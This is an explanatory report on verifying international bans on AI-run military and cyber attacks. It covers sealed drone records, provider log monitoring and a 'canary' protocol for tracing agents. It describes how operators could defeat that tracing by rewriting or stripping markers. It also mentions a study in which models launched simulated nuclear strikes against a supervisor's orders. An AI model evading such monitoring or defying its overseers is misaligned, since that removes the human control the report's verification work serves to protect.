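The fingerprint is a hash, the same kind of calculation that Reinhold and his colleagues use to compare software flaws. One common hash function, SHA-256, turns any file into 64 characters, whether the file is one word or the whole Book of Genesis. Even a small change to the file gives a different string. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the one for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to write a different text that gives the same string. Someone might guess a short description of a software flaw and confirm the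 guess by hashing it, but guessing several minutes of video is hopeless.

The scheme works as follows, with some details from Altmann's later version:

1. A recorder at the control station stores what the operator saw, a video of her hands on the controls, the commands she gave, and codes that identify her and the responsible commander.
2. When she orders an attack, a second device calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone may know how it works.
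3. A glass box on the weapon notes when the weapon fired. It also receives the control station's hash, which is evidence that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors visit from time to time and collect the hashes and times from both boxes. These reveal nothing useful about the battle.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack, which it has chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It hashes the record and compares the result with the string it already has.

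Suppose an Estmark drone destroys a Norland radar station. The control station's box sealed the order at 14:07:12 and the drone's box recorded the missile leaving at 14:07:15, so the order could have caused the launch. If the drone's box had instead recorded 14:07:09, the missile would have left before anyone at that station ordered it. If an officer edited the video the next day, the change would be detectable because the video would no longer match its hash.

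Altmann expects the scheme to cost very little, since armed forces already record their remote attacks and hashing software is widely used. He also lists signs that should prompt a request for records, such as a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it, but the record could still be false, because a state that controls the room, the cameras and the staff might stage the events recorded. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult. Altmann lists methods of cheating among the subjects that researchers still need to study.

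A state could also keep some weapons out of the scheme by never registering them. International nuclear inspectors met this problem when they concentrated on the facilities that states declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although all the weapons programmes involved became known or ended before they produced a bomb. An attack with an unregistered drone would by itself break the treaty, but Norland would have to show whose drone it was, with the same sort of evidence that UN experts collected at Abqaiq.

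Even an honest record may show only that the operator agreed with a machine's assessment, but it is still better evidence than a log of approvals because it shows what was on her screen and how long she looked at it. Gubrud and Altmann want to require that the commander be able to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment or machine-processed sensor data. Few modern weapons could meet this standard, since software processes nearly every picture before an officer sees it. A treaty that armies would sign would probably have to allow some machine assistance, and the parties would then argue over how much.

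### Opening only part of the weapon

In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) is more hopeful about inspections before an attack. He agrees that no military will show outsiders all of a weapon's software, but points out that a drone has many subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapons release. Inspectors don't need to see most of them to check whether AI can fire the weapon.

He would divide the drone into two kinds of zones. "Quarantine zones" are closed to inspectors, who assume they contain AI. "Verification zones" are open to inspectors, and one of them must contain the weapons release. Inspectors then trace which zones can send instructions to the release. They can rule out AI control if orders to fire can come only from an open zone that a person operates, but not if a closed zone can send one. Designers could leave out any physical connection between the zones or add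 a checkpoint, a short piece of software that blocks forbidden instructions and that inspectors could read in full.

Mittelsteadt admits that engineers would have to redesign many existing weapons because their subsystems are too interconnected to separate. Greater openness would also make the weapons more vulnerable to hackers. He offers four further tools, some for the first inspection and some for detecting later changes.

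| Tool | What inspectors would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inspection | Look for processors designed for AI in the firing system or connected to it | Ordinary processors can also run AI, especially in a small drone |
| Code hashing | Hash the approved code and compare it at later visits | Any change alters the hash, including a harmless repair |
| Code scrambling | Keep a working but unreadable copy of the code for comparison | In 2021, the best methods took about a day to break |
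| Radiation sensor | Record the electromagnetic radiation a computer gives off as it runs, and look for new patterns | Worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming also change the pattern |

Research funded by the US military found that a method much like the radiation sensor detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. A treaty organisation would also need false alarms to be rare. If Estmark had 500 drones and each sensor gave one false alarm every 500 days, the inspectors would receive one false alarm a day on average. They would have to either revisit Estmark's bases constantly or start ignoring the alarms.

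Code hashing has a similar problem. Armed forces update their software often, and each update changes the hash. The inspectors would know that something had changed, but not whether Estmark had fixed the fuel gauge or given the drone permission to fire. Zones would help, because the organisation could hash only the code for the weapons release and its checkpoint, which should rarely need changes.

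A more basic difficulty for a ban on delivery coordination is that inspectors can use the zones to confirm that a machine is unable to fire alone, but not to learn how much of the plan a person made. Mittelsteadt allows for "centaur checkpoints", which let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but stop it from sending the order to fire. A drone with such a checkpoint could pass an inspection for human control over firing even if an AI system had chosen the targets, the route and the timing, and prompted the officer when to press the button.

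### Would any of this work for nuclear weapons?

Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people or non-strategic military targets, but they say states may need stronger ones for strategic weapons.

One reason is that a missile destroys itself and any box it carries when it hits its target. Altmann suggests that such weapons could send their data to the control station, which would calculate both hashes. But then all the evidence would come from one place under the accused state's control, which would remove much of the value of comparing two separate boxes.

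The delay is a greater problem, because the organisation would ask for records months after the attack, too late to affect the fighting. After a large nuclear exchange, there might be nobody left to provide the records or use them. Sealed records could still be useful after a single launch, such as Estmark's missile at the naval base. They could show when the radar warning appeared, what the AI system recommended and whether the general took six minutes or six seconds to decide. If Estmark agreed to hand over the records, Norland could compare them with the general's account.

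States could also seal the records of nuclear exercises and test launches. Outsiders would then have some evidence of how officers normally use their AI systems without having to wait for a war. The evidence would be weak, because a state could rehearse one procedure and plan to use another.

Mittelsteadt wrote about machines such as drones, and most of NC3 would have to be a closed zone. His method might still suit the last step, where someone sends the launch command. The Future of Life Institute's framework already calls for a physical gap between that step and the systems for warning and advice. In principle, inspectors could confirm that no cable or radio link crosses the gap. This would rule out a launch by software alone, but a general could still read an AI system's advice on one screen and type it into another.

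The inspectors would also see the exact point through which every launch order must pass, which few governments would show to a rival. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between inspection and secrecy is especially severe here. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that attempts to ease it can backfire, because measures that limit what inspectors see leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance.

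### What an unverified promise is worth

If outsiders cannot check a promise of human control, the promise depends on each government's own reasons for keeping it. These reasons are strong for nuclear launches, because a leader who lets a machine decide whether to launch risks starting a war by mistake and gives up the greatest power of the office.

Experiments give leaders further reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study in which five language models played military and foreign policy decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, researchers reported simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Both studies were role-playing exercises with models that are now out of date, so they don't show how a purpose-built military system would behave.

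In the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built a system called Perimeter to pass on the order. According to later accounts by people involved, Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, leaving the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. No treaty required them to keep people in control. They also kept Perimeter secret, so the Americans could not have learned from a Soviet pledge of human control how much of the system was automated.

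Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has compliance measures. These examples are encouraging but rather easy, because an army gives up little by obeying. Gubrud and Altmann's case for compliance in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* also relies on inspections and intelligence, which are meant to ensure that no state finds cheating worth the risk.

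The opposite view is that an unverified promise restrains only honest countries. Whether this puts an honest country at a disadvantage depends on what happens if the other side cheats. Suppose Estmark secretly automates its launch decisions and can respond in two minutes instead of ten. If Norland's missiles are on submarines that Estmark cannot find, Norland can survive an attack and decide afterwards, so it has no reason to copy Estmark. Estmark has mainly increased the risk of an accident, which is bad for both countries and gives neither an advantage. If Norland's missiles are on land and Estmark might destroy them all, Norland's leaders may feel that ten minutes is too long to take to respond, and even a suspicion of cheating could persuade them to automate.

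States are therefore most likely to keep this promise to each other if their weapons would survive a first strike. The Future of Life Institute and its partner note that China depends more than the other four recognised nuclear powers on mobile land-based launchers, which have to stay hidden. If AI helped American satellites find those launchers, China would have a stronger reason to automate, whatever its leaders had promised.

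Self-interest is a weaker safeguard in conventional war, where speed is often an advantage. Altmann observes that when enemies are equally capable, a side that waits for a person to think can lose its target, or lose its own weapons before they fire. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The American strategy for connecting sensors and commanders has a similar purpose.

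This is a problem for the Shenzhen understanding, under which people should stay involved in military AI decisions. On nuclear launches, it adds little to what Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already promised in Lima, which both countries have good reasons to do anyway. It also covers conventional operations, which is new, but there both countries have reasons to break it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that states could ban some military uses of AI if they clearly defined the banned uses and could verify compliance. The Shenzhen understanding meets neither condition, and even a sealed record of every attack would not settle what counts as being "involved".

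The understanding may still do some good. If Scott Bessent's account of the meeting is right, an American or Chinese officer who objects to an automated weapon can now cite his own president. Liao worries that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A written list of those decisions would give officers a standard to train to, even if no foreigner could check whether they followed it.

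The two governments could also test part of the verification before negotiating a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. Altmann suggests sealed records as one such measure, with a trusted intermediary to hold the hashes and confirm that a recording is authentic. The United States and China could start with one type of armed drone and ask a country such as Switzerland to hold the hashes. The trial would not cover nuclear weapons, but it would show whether the boxes work outside a laboratory and whether either government will hand over a record on request.

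## What could be monitored at AI developers and data centres?

An AI agent often runs on a company's computers, unlike a drone or missile, which belongs to the armed force that launches it. The AI provider's logs and the data centre's chips may therefore hold evidence that an attacker cannot delete.

A provider's logs are more useful for monitoring a ban on AI-run attacks than data on chips and electricity use, because they show what people do with a model and not just how much computing is going on. However, logging is also easier to avoid.

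### What providers can do

A provider can scan its customers' requests with a classifier, a program that flags suspicious text. The provider can then refuse the request, have an employee review the case, or close the account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

Providers can also check who their customers are. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations for a government-issued identity document before giving them access to certain advanced models. Such checks deter careless criminals and give investigators a name to follow up. They are much weaker against an intelligence service, because its government can issue it passports in false names.

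Providers can reserve their strongest cyber features for customers they have vetted, such as security companies and power grid operators. If only 300 organisations can use a feature and an attack clearly depended on it, investigators have a short list to start from. This works only if nobody else offers a similar model to everyone.

AI providers publish threat reports, but each company decides which cases to include and how much evidence to give, so the reports are a poor basis for accusing a government. A treaty could improve them by requiring providers to hash their logs every day and deposit the hashes with an outside body, so that any later changes to the logs could be detected. Altmann proposes a similar system for drone records.

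### A billion sessions

Even an excellent classifier raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles a billion sessions in a month and 100 of them are forbidden attacks. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the innocent sessions. (These figures are invented.) It finds 99 attacks but also flags about 100,000 innocent sessions, so only about one alert in a thousand is real. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need more than nine years of full-time work to check one month's alerts.

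A classifier with a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower would still flag 1,000 innocent sessions, or about ten for every attack. Attackers also try to look innocent. A request to test a company's defences may be worded identically whether or not the company has agreed to the test.

Searching becomes much easier once a victim knows when the attack took place. A billion short sessions spread evenly over 30 days come to about 23,000 a minute. If Norland's engineers know to within two minutes when an agent read a particular file, the provider needs to search only about 46,000 sessions. The same classifier would wrongly flag about five of them, so an alert would have roughly a one-in-six chance of being real. But a time window doesn't help to find an attack that nobody has noticed, so providers would still need to monitor everyone.

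### Leaving a marker for the agent to read

The protocol that Chocron and colleagues designed relies on such a window and involves five parties. The *operator* deploys the *agent*, which harms a *victim*. The *vendor* hosts the model and records each request and the account that made it. The *authority*, perhaps a police force or an online platform's abuse team, acts for the victim and has the vendor's permission to make enquiries. The authority can watch what the agent does in the outside world, which the vendor cannot see, but only the vendor can see whose account the agent uses.

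To connect the two, the authority plants a marker, which Chocron and his colleagues call a "canary", in something the agent will read. If Norland's police were the authority, they would proceed as follows:

1. They choose a marker and put it in the agent's way. If the agent answers messages, they can simply send it one. If it is moving through a network, they have to guess which machine it will visit next and leave the marker there.
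2. They record when the agent reads the marker, for example by setting a file to raise an alert when something opens it.
3. They send the marker and a narrow time window to every vendor that might be hosting the model.
4. Each vendor searches its own logs for that window and ranks the sessions that match.
5. The vendor with a match can warn or suspend the account, or give the police its details if the law allows.

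The simplest marker is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference number or file name. The agent passes the string to its model along with everything else it reads, so the string appears in the vendor's log. There is practically no chance that an innocent session contains the same random string at the same moment. Any long passage that is unique within the window can also be a marker. Norland might therefore be able to use a file that the agent read on the night of the blackout, provided the vendor still had its logs when the technician found the intrusion nine days later.

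An operator who expects this can run a program that rewrites everything before it reaches the vendor, destroying the string. For such cases, Chocron and his colleagues use markers based on meaning, such as a web page's purpose, layout and style, or a caller's mood. Each property is common, so the authority secretly picks several at random from a list of about thirty and rewrites the page or message to include them. Picking five from thirty, for example, gives 142,506 possible combinations. The vendor reports a session as a match if its classifier finds enough of the chosen properties.

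Chocron and his colleagues tested the protocol on artificial conversations, on real web pages and on a hacking agent that attempted fifteen practice break-ins in an isolated environment. When nobody filtered what the agent read, they recovered every string they had planted in the conversations and practice break-ins. The table gives their results for sets of five markers based on meaning. "Targeted removal" means the operator knows every possible marker and rewrites any it finds, but doesn't know which five the authority chose.

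| Setting | Markers needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted removal | Innocent sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 4 of 5 | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

General rewording does little to help an attacker, except in conversations. Targeted removal works better, but it can destroy information the agent needs. In separate runs with six markers, targeted removal cut the hacking agent's success rate from 39 to 17 per cent. An operator could also discard every session that contains enough properties from the list, regardless of which five the authority had picked. In one version of the hacking test, this also discarded 43 per cent of the innocent sessions.

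The false-match rates are high for a large provider. At 3.6 per cent, a search of 46,000 sessions would produce about 1,700 false matches. If the police could plant a second and then a third set of markers, and chance matches were independent, the number would fall to about 60 and then to two. The real session would match in all three searches about 90 per cent of the time. Chance matches are probably not fully independent, because an account that often handles similar pages could match again.

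The rate for the hacking agent is also uncertain, because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, of which about five matched by chance. In two of the three settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise, and Chocron and his colleagues did not test whether it did. They used experimental data, not a commercial provider's live logs. The protocol also assumes that the vendor is honest and keeps its logs long enough, and that the authority can place a marker where the agent will read it. If these assumptions hold, Norland learns which account the agent used, but would still have to trace the account holder by the older methods.

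### Checking large training runs

The other approach starts from the hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, proposes a way for governments to check each other's training of large models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and for the largest models this takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months.

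Under Shavit's plan, each chip would save a copy and a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. The chip's owner would keep a record of the training, including the data and settings. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and compare the hashes with the record. They would also check, without seeing the owner's secrets, that the recorded training would have produced those weights. Governments would register every chip from the factory onwards, so nobody could build up a hidden stock.

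Checking a fairly small sample of chips can be enough to catch a forbidden training run. Suppose Estmark has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for such a run. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, a chip in the run has about a 95 per cent chance of saving evidence within a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.95 per cent chance of exposing Estmark, and inspectors who check 240 chips have about a 90 per cent chance of catching it. In 2023 Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a large training run anywhere in a world with ten million such chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

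But an AI-run attack does not require a training run. Estmark could run an existing model on a single server with eight chips. The same 240 inspections would then have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding one of the eight, and a 90 per cent chance would require checking about 26,000 chips. Even if the inspectors found one, the saved weights would show which model was on the chip but not what anyone had asked it to do, because the weights are the same whether the model is repairing Norland's network or attacking it.

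### Checking what a data centre declares

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, chips could prove their location remotely by answering a signal from a server whose position is known. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server if its reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending the signal. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place, so the method needs chips that resist tampering.

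Inspectors could also check how a data centre uses its computing time. A centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The owner declares every job, and the inspectors repeat parts of some of them in a data centre that both sides trust. If they can confirm 710,000 chip-hours, at most 10,000 remain for anything secret. That is far too little for a large training run, but enough to run an eight-chip server for 52 days.

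Another of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, which separates training from use even more sharply, would limit how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. The group could still answer users' requests but could not efficiently join a large training run. The limit would therefore not stop the chips from running a trained model that carries out attacks, which is what a ban on AI-run attacks needs to prevent.

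*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six layers, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. The layers are meant for activities that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. The right-hand column of the table is based on the paper's comments about small-scale use.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn | Could it reveal one server running an attack? |
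|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been doing, from its own records | Possibly |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips matches the declared work | Possibly |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared jobs account for all the computing | Unlikely, because a small job fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Unlikely, because few people need to know |
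| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepts reveal | Unlikely, for the same reason |

The two most promising layers are also among the hardest to build. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likewise leaves for future work how a state might evade such checks and how to stop it.

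*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a method for checking how AI is used. Estmark's data centres would produce cryptographic fingerprints of all the data they processed, including the requests to a model and its answers. Later, Estmark would take the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries had helped to build and secure. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints and run Norland's tests on it. Norland would see the results but not the data, and Estmark would not see the tests, so it couldn't prepare for them.

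Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. One of Norland's tests might then search Estmark's records for attacks on foreign networks. It would have to be a classifier and, like a provider's, would raise false alarms and have trouble distinguishing an attack from an authorised security test. It could examine only the data centres that Estmark had declared or Norland had found.

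Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights locked inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely, so that inspectors know about every use of the model. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which only approved chips can decrypt the weights. This could work for a powerful model that has never left its developer, but not once someone has published or stolen the weights.

### Open-weight models and small computers

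The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026).

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. The better of the two open models it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and did about as well as closed models from February. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model from November 2025, though no model faced defenders trying to stop it. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. When the other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, AISI just asked again.

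The estimate may already be out of date. AISI warned that the estimate did not show whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models made in April. In preliminary British and American tests reported in Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in mid-July, did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from the narrowing gap between open and closed models that it is too late to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. That seems right for abilities open models already have, because nobody can recall the copies. But a delay of several months is still useful, since defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before everyone has a similar tool. Attackers who want the best model must also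 use a provider, which can keep logs, though a government planning an attack on a power grid could easily wait half a year for an open model to avoid being logged.

An AI-run cyber attack would not need much computing either. AISI estimated that a full run of its simulated network attack would cost $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's advertised prices. Price is not a direct measure of computing, and a real attack could cost far more, but $1.19 buys very little computing compared with the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

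Small models can run on even less. Shavit pointed out that people can copy a trained model undetectably and run it on the graphics chips in gaming computers. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful of these chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so governments might have to regulate them too or have manufacturers limit their capabilities. Shavit rejected any attempt to police everyone's personal computer as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". A government willing to do this at home would also be unlikely to be able to do it in a rival country.

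### Stolen accounts and secret systems

Identity checks don't work against stolen accounts, because the provider has checked the account's owner rather than the thief. The tracing protocol would still find the session, so the provider could stop the attack. It could also look at where the thief had logged in from and when activity on the account had changed. These clues might lead to another rented server. A chip register would not help, because the provider owns the chips legally and uses them for its declared business.

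A provider could also help a state hide its use of a model. If Estmark's cyber command used an Estmark company's model, the government could order the company to report no match when Norland asked. Chocron and his colleagues exclude cases where the vendor colludes with the operator. Norland could get honest answers from several other foreign providers and still not learn whether Estmark had used the company's model.

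If the cyber command ran a model in its own building, outsiders would depend mainly on spies, defectors and whatever inspections Estmark allowed. Baker and colleagues point out that a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, at least one report is almost certain among 1,000 people, as a large training project might have, but the chance is about 6 per cent in a team of twelve.

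In the case of WMD delivery, a provider's monitoring might catch an armed group that asked a commercial model to plan a drone attack, but not a nuclear power that runs its own planning software. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree. They are mainly concerned with mobile devices. A planning system in a bunker is not mobile, but few governments would be more willing to let inspectors examine it than to let them examine a mobile device.

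Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models, given a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Such training might stop a customer who rents a model. But a state that has the weights can often remove the refusals with further training, and a state that trains its own model doesn't have to include them.

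### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages and business plans. If providers have to keep these conversations in case a foreign government wants to search them, hackers could also steal them. Chocron and his colleagues reply that under their protocol, the provider runs the search itself and the authority does not see unrelated conversations. With a short window, providers also need not keep everything forever, although deleting logs early would help an attacker whose intrusion is discovered months later.

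Governments could abuse the protocol too. Estmark's security police could plant a marker on a dissident website and ask which accounts had sent agents to read it. Chocron and his colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and record them all for audit. They also want someone to review each match before the provider acts on it. These rules are sensible but don't settle who counts as authorised. A treaty that gave Estmark's police the same rights as Norland's would probably lose the support of the companies whose logs it needed.

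Companies also worry about their own secrets. A competitor who obtained a model's weights would have the product without paying to develop it, and the training data and methods are valuable too. Shavit suggests that owners could remove the storage from their servers and send the chips to a neutral site for inspection, so that no inspector enters the data centre. Training would be somewhat slower, because thousands of chips may have to wait while one of them saves its weights.

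Cryptography offers a more general answer. Some recent AI chips support "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. In *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (2026), Ben Harack describes a demonstration in which AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without revealing that data to each other. He argues that companies and regulators could use the method widely today.

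Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate power. A chip that blocks forbidden work makes a treaty easier to enforce, but whoever controls the blocking mechanism might be able to shut down another country's data centres. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Harack is optimistic about existing chips, but not for protecting state secrets. The chips' designers did not build confidential computing to withstand a determined attack by a country such as the United States or China, and he thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it against either. His proposed solution is the neutral data centre, but nobody has built one. To use it, Estmark's cyber command would have to hand over records of its operations, including the names of its targets, and trust a building that Norland's engineers had helped to design.

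## Who could investigate a suspected violation, and what would follow?

Norland and Estmark would each distrust an investigation that the other ran, so they might hand the case to an international body. States have twice created such a body with the power to name a culprit, both times to investigate chemical attacks in Syria's civil war.

### Naming the culprit in Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin within a month, but they had no authority to identify who had used it. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up the stockpile it declared. After later reports of chlorine attacks, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, sent a fact-finding mission that could also establish only whether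 an attack had happened.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism. This UN and OPCW team was to identify, as far as feasible, who had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks in Syria. By late October 2017 the team had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. One of the four was the attack on Khan Shaykhun, where impurities in the sarin matched the government's stockpile.

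Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, because they considered it too dangerous, and had taken no samples at the air base from which the bomber had supposedly flown. These were real gaps, although samples supplied by the Syrian government also contained sarin. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate two days before the Khan Shaykhun report appeared. It vetoed two more attempts to extend it in November, and the mandate then expired.

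Britain and its allies took the matter to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of whom has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team names those it has "reasonable grounds" to believe were responsible. Commissions of inquiry often use this standard, which is lower than a criminal court's. In its first four reports, from 2020 to 2024, the team blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks and Islamic State for one.

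The report on Douma, where chlorine killed 43 people in April 2018, shows how much the team could do without access to Syria. The team used 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and computer models of how the gas spread. It also investigated the Syrian and Russian suggestion that the attack was staged, but found no concrete information to support it. The case remained controversial, partly because two former OPCW inspectors had disputed the earlier finding that chlorine was used.

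The formal penalty was mild. In April 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any state. Heavier, military responses had come much sooner. American missiles hit a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the investigators named the government. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week after the Douma attack, nearly five years before the OPCW team reported.

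If Norland's government wanted to retaliate, it probably wouldn't wait for an international report either. The report would be more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to keep sanctions in place, and for persuading countries without their own intelligence.

The OPCW could investigate an AI-coordinated chemical attack in much the same way. The 2018 decision also allows any member attacked on its own territory to ask for help identifying the attacker. But the team's evidence concerned the gas, the cylinders and the helicopters, and such evidence would not show whether an officer or a program had chosen the target.

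### Biological weapons and Trump's AI system

Biological weapons have no equivalent of the OPCW. Under an arrangement dating from 1987, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack if any member state asks. The inspectors at Ghouta worked under this arrangement. The Security Council veto does not apply, but the experts need permission to enter the country, and they are asked to establish what happened, not who did it. They have not yet investigated a biological attack.

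Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can also complain to the Security Council. Russia became the first to do so in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Any of those three could have vetoed the inquiry even if Russia's evidence had been much better.

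In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would help to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he gave few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes what such a system could do under the existing rules. It could read the reports that members voluntarily file each year, compare them with scientific papers, patents and purchases, and flag anything odd. For example, if a busy laboratory suddenly stopped publishing, a human analyst could look into it and a government could ask for an explanation.

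This would produce leads but not proof, and the leads would mostly concern relatively open countries, where they are less needed. Of the 113 states that filed reports, 74 restricted access to theirs. A system that used only the public reports would cover the other 39 states in detail and provide much less information about the rest. A state with a secret weapons programme could also plant false information in the sources the system used.

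As Georgetown Security Studies Review points out, an AI system cannot create inspection powers that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have refused to grant since the 1970s. Their last big attempt to agree on verification failed in 2001. A working group set up in 2022 had produced only draft reports by its seventh session in December 2025, and those recommended another working group on compliance and verification. Washington's specific plans for the AI system were still unclear at that point. The article recommends a one-year voluntary trial, which seems sensible but would not help anyone trace an attack.

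### Proposals for a cyber tribunal without judges

Microsoft proposed an international attribution body in 2016. It would have brought together technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to examine major attacks and publish the evidence when a state was responsible. The company's president, Brad Smith, repeated the idea in 2017 and compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

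Later that year the research organisation RAND published *Stateless Attribution*, a study that Microsoft had commissioned. It recommended a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical specialists, legal scholars and policy experts, with no government representatives. Victims would ask for help and share their data, and the consortium would publish its findings and methods so that others could check them.

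Leaving governments out makes the consortium more independent but deprives it of some of the best evidence. Although its experts could compare code as well as anyone, they would lack the intercepts and informants that usually connect hackers to a government. Microsoft's version might obtain some of this intelligence, but from governments with an interest in the result.

Companies aren't neutral either. Many of the leading security firms are American and work for the US government. Kaspersky, the Moscow company that exposed the forgery in Olympic Destroyer, would be an obvious member of any consortium of investigators, but in 2024 the United States banned sales of its software on national security grounds. Russia would see a consortium without Kaspersky as Western, and the US government would probably give little help to one that included it.

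| Investigator | Who takes part | Access to evidence | Main threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Investigative Mechanism (2015–2017) | UN and OPCW staff | Samples, witnesses, some access to Syria | Any permanent member of the Security Council could end it |
| OPCW identification team (since 2018) | OPCW staff | Samples, witnesses, images; Syria refused to cooperate | Depends on a majority of the convention's members |
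| UN Secretary-General's investigations | Experts and laboratories that states nominate | Sites that the host government opens | Host government can refuse entry |
| Microsoft's proposal (2016) | Governments, companies, academics, civil society | Victims' data, perhaps some intelligence | Governments choose what to share |
| RAND's proposal (2017) | Companies and academics, no governments | Victims' data, no secret intelligence | Companies' home countries and customers |
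| Group of allied governments | Intelligence agencies and ministers | Secret intelligence and victims' data | Shared interests against the accused |

Neither proposal has led to a working body. The CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft helped to found in Geneva in 2019, assists victims and documents attacks, but no group of states has asked it to judge those attacks. The most obvious reason is that no cyber equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention exists. The Convention's members had already accepted inspections and a common organisation before they asked that organisation to name culprits.

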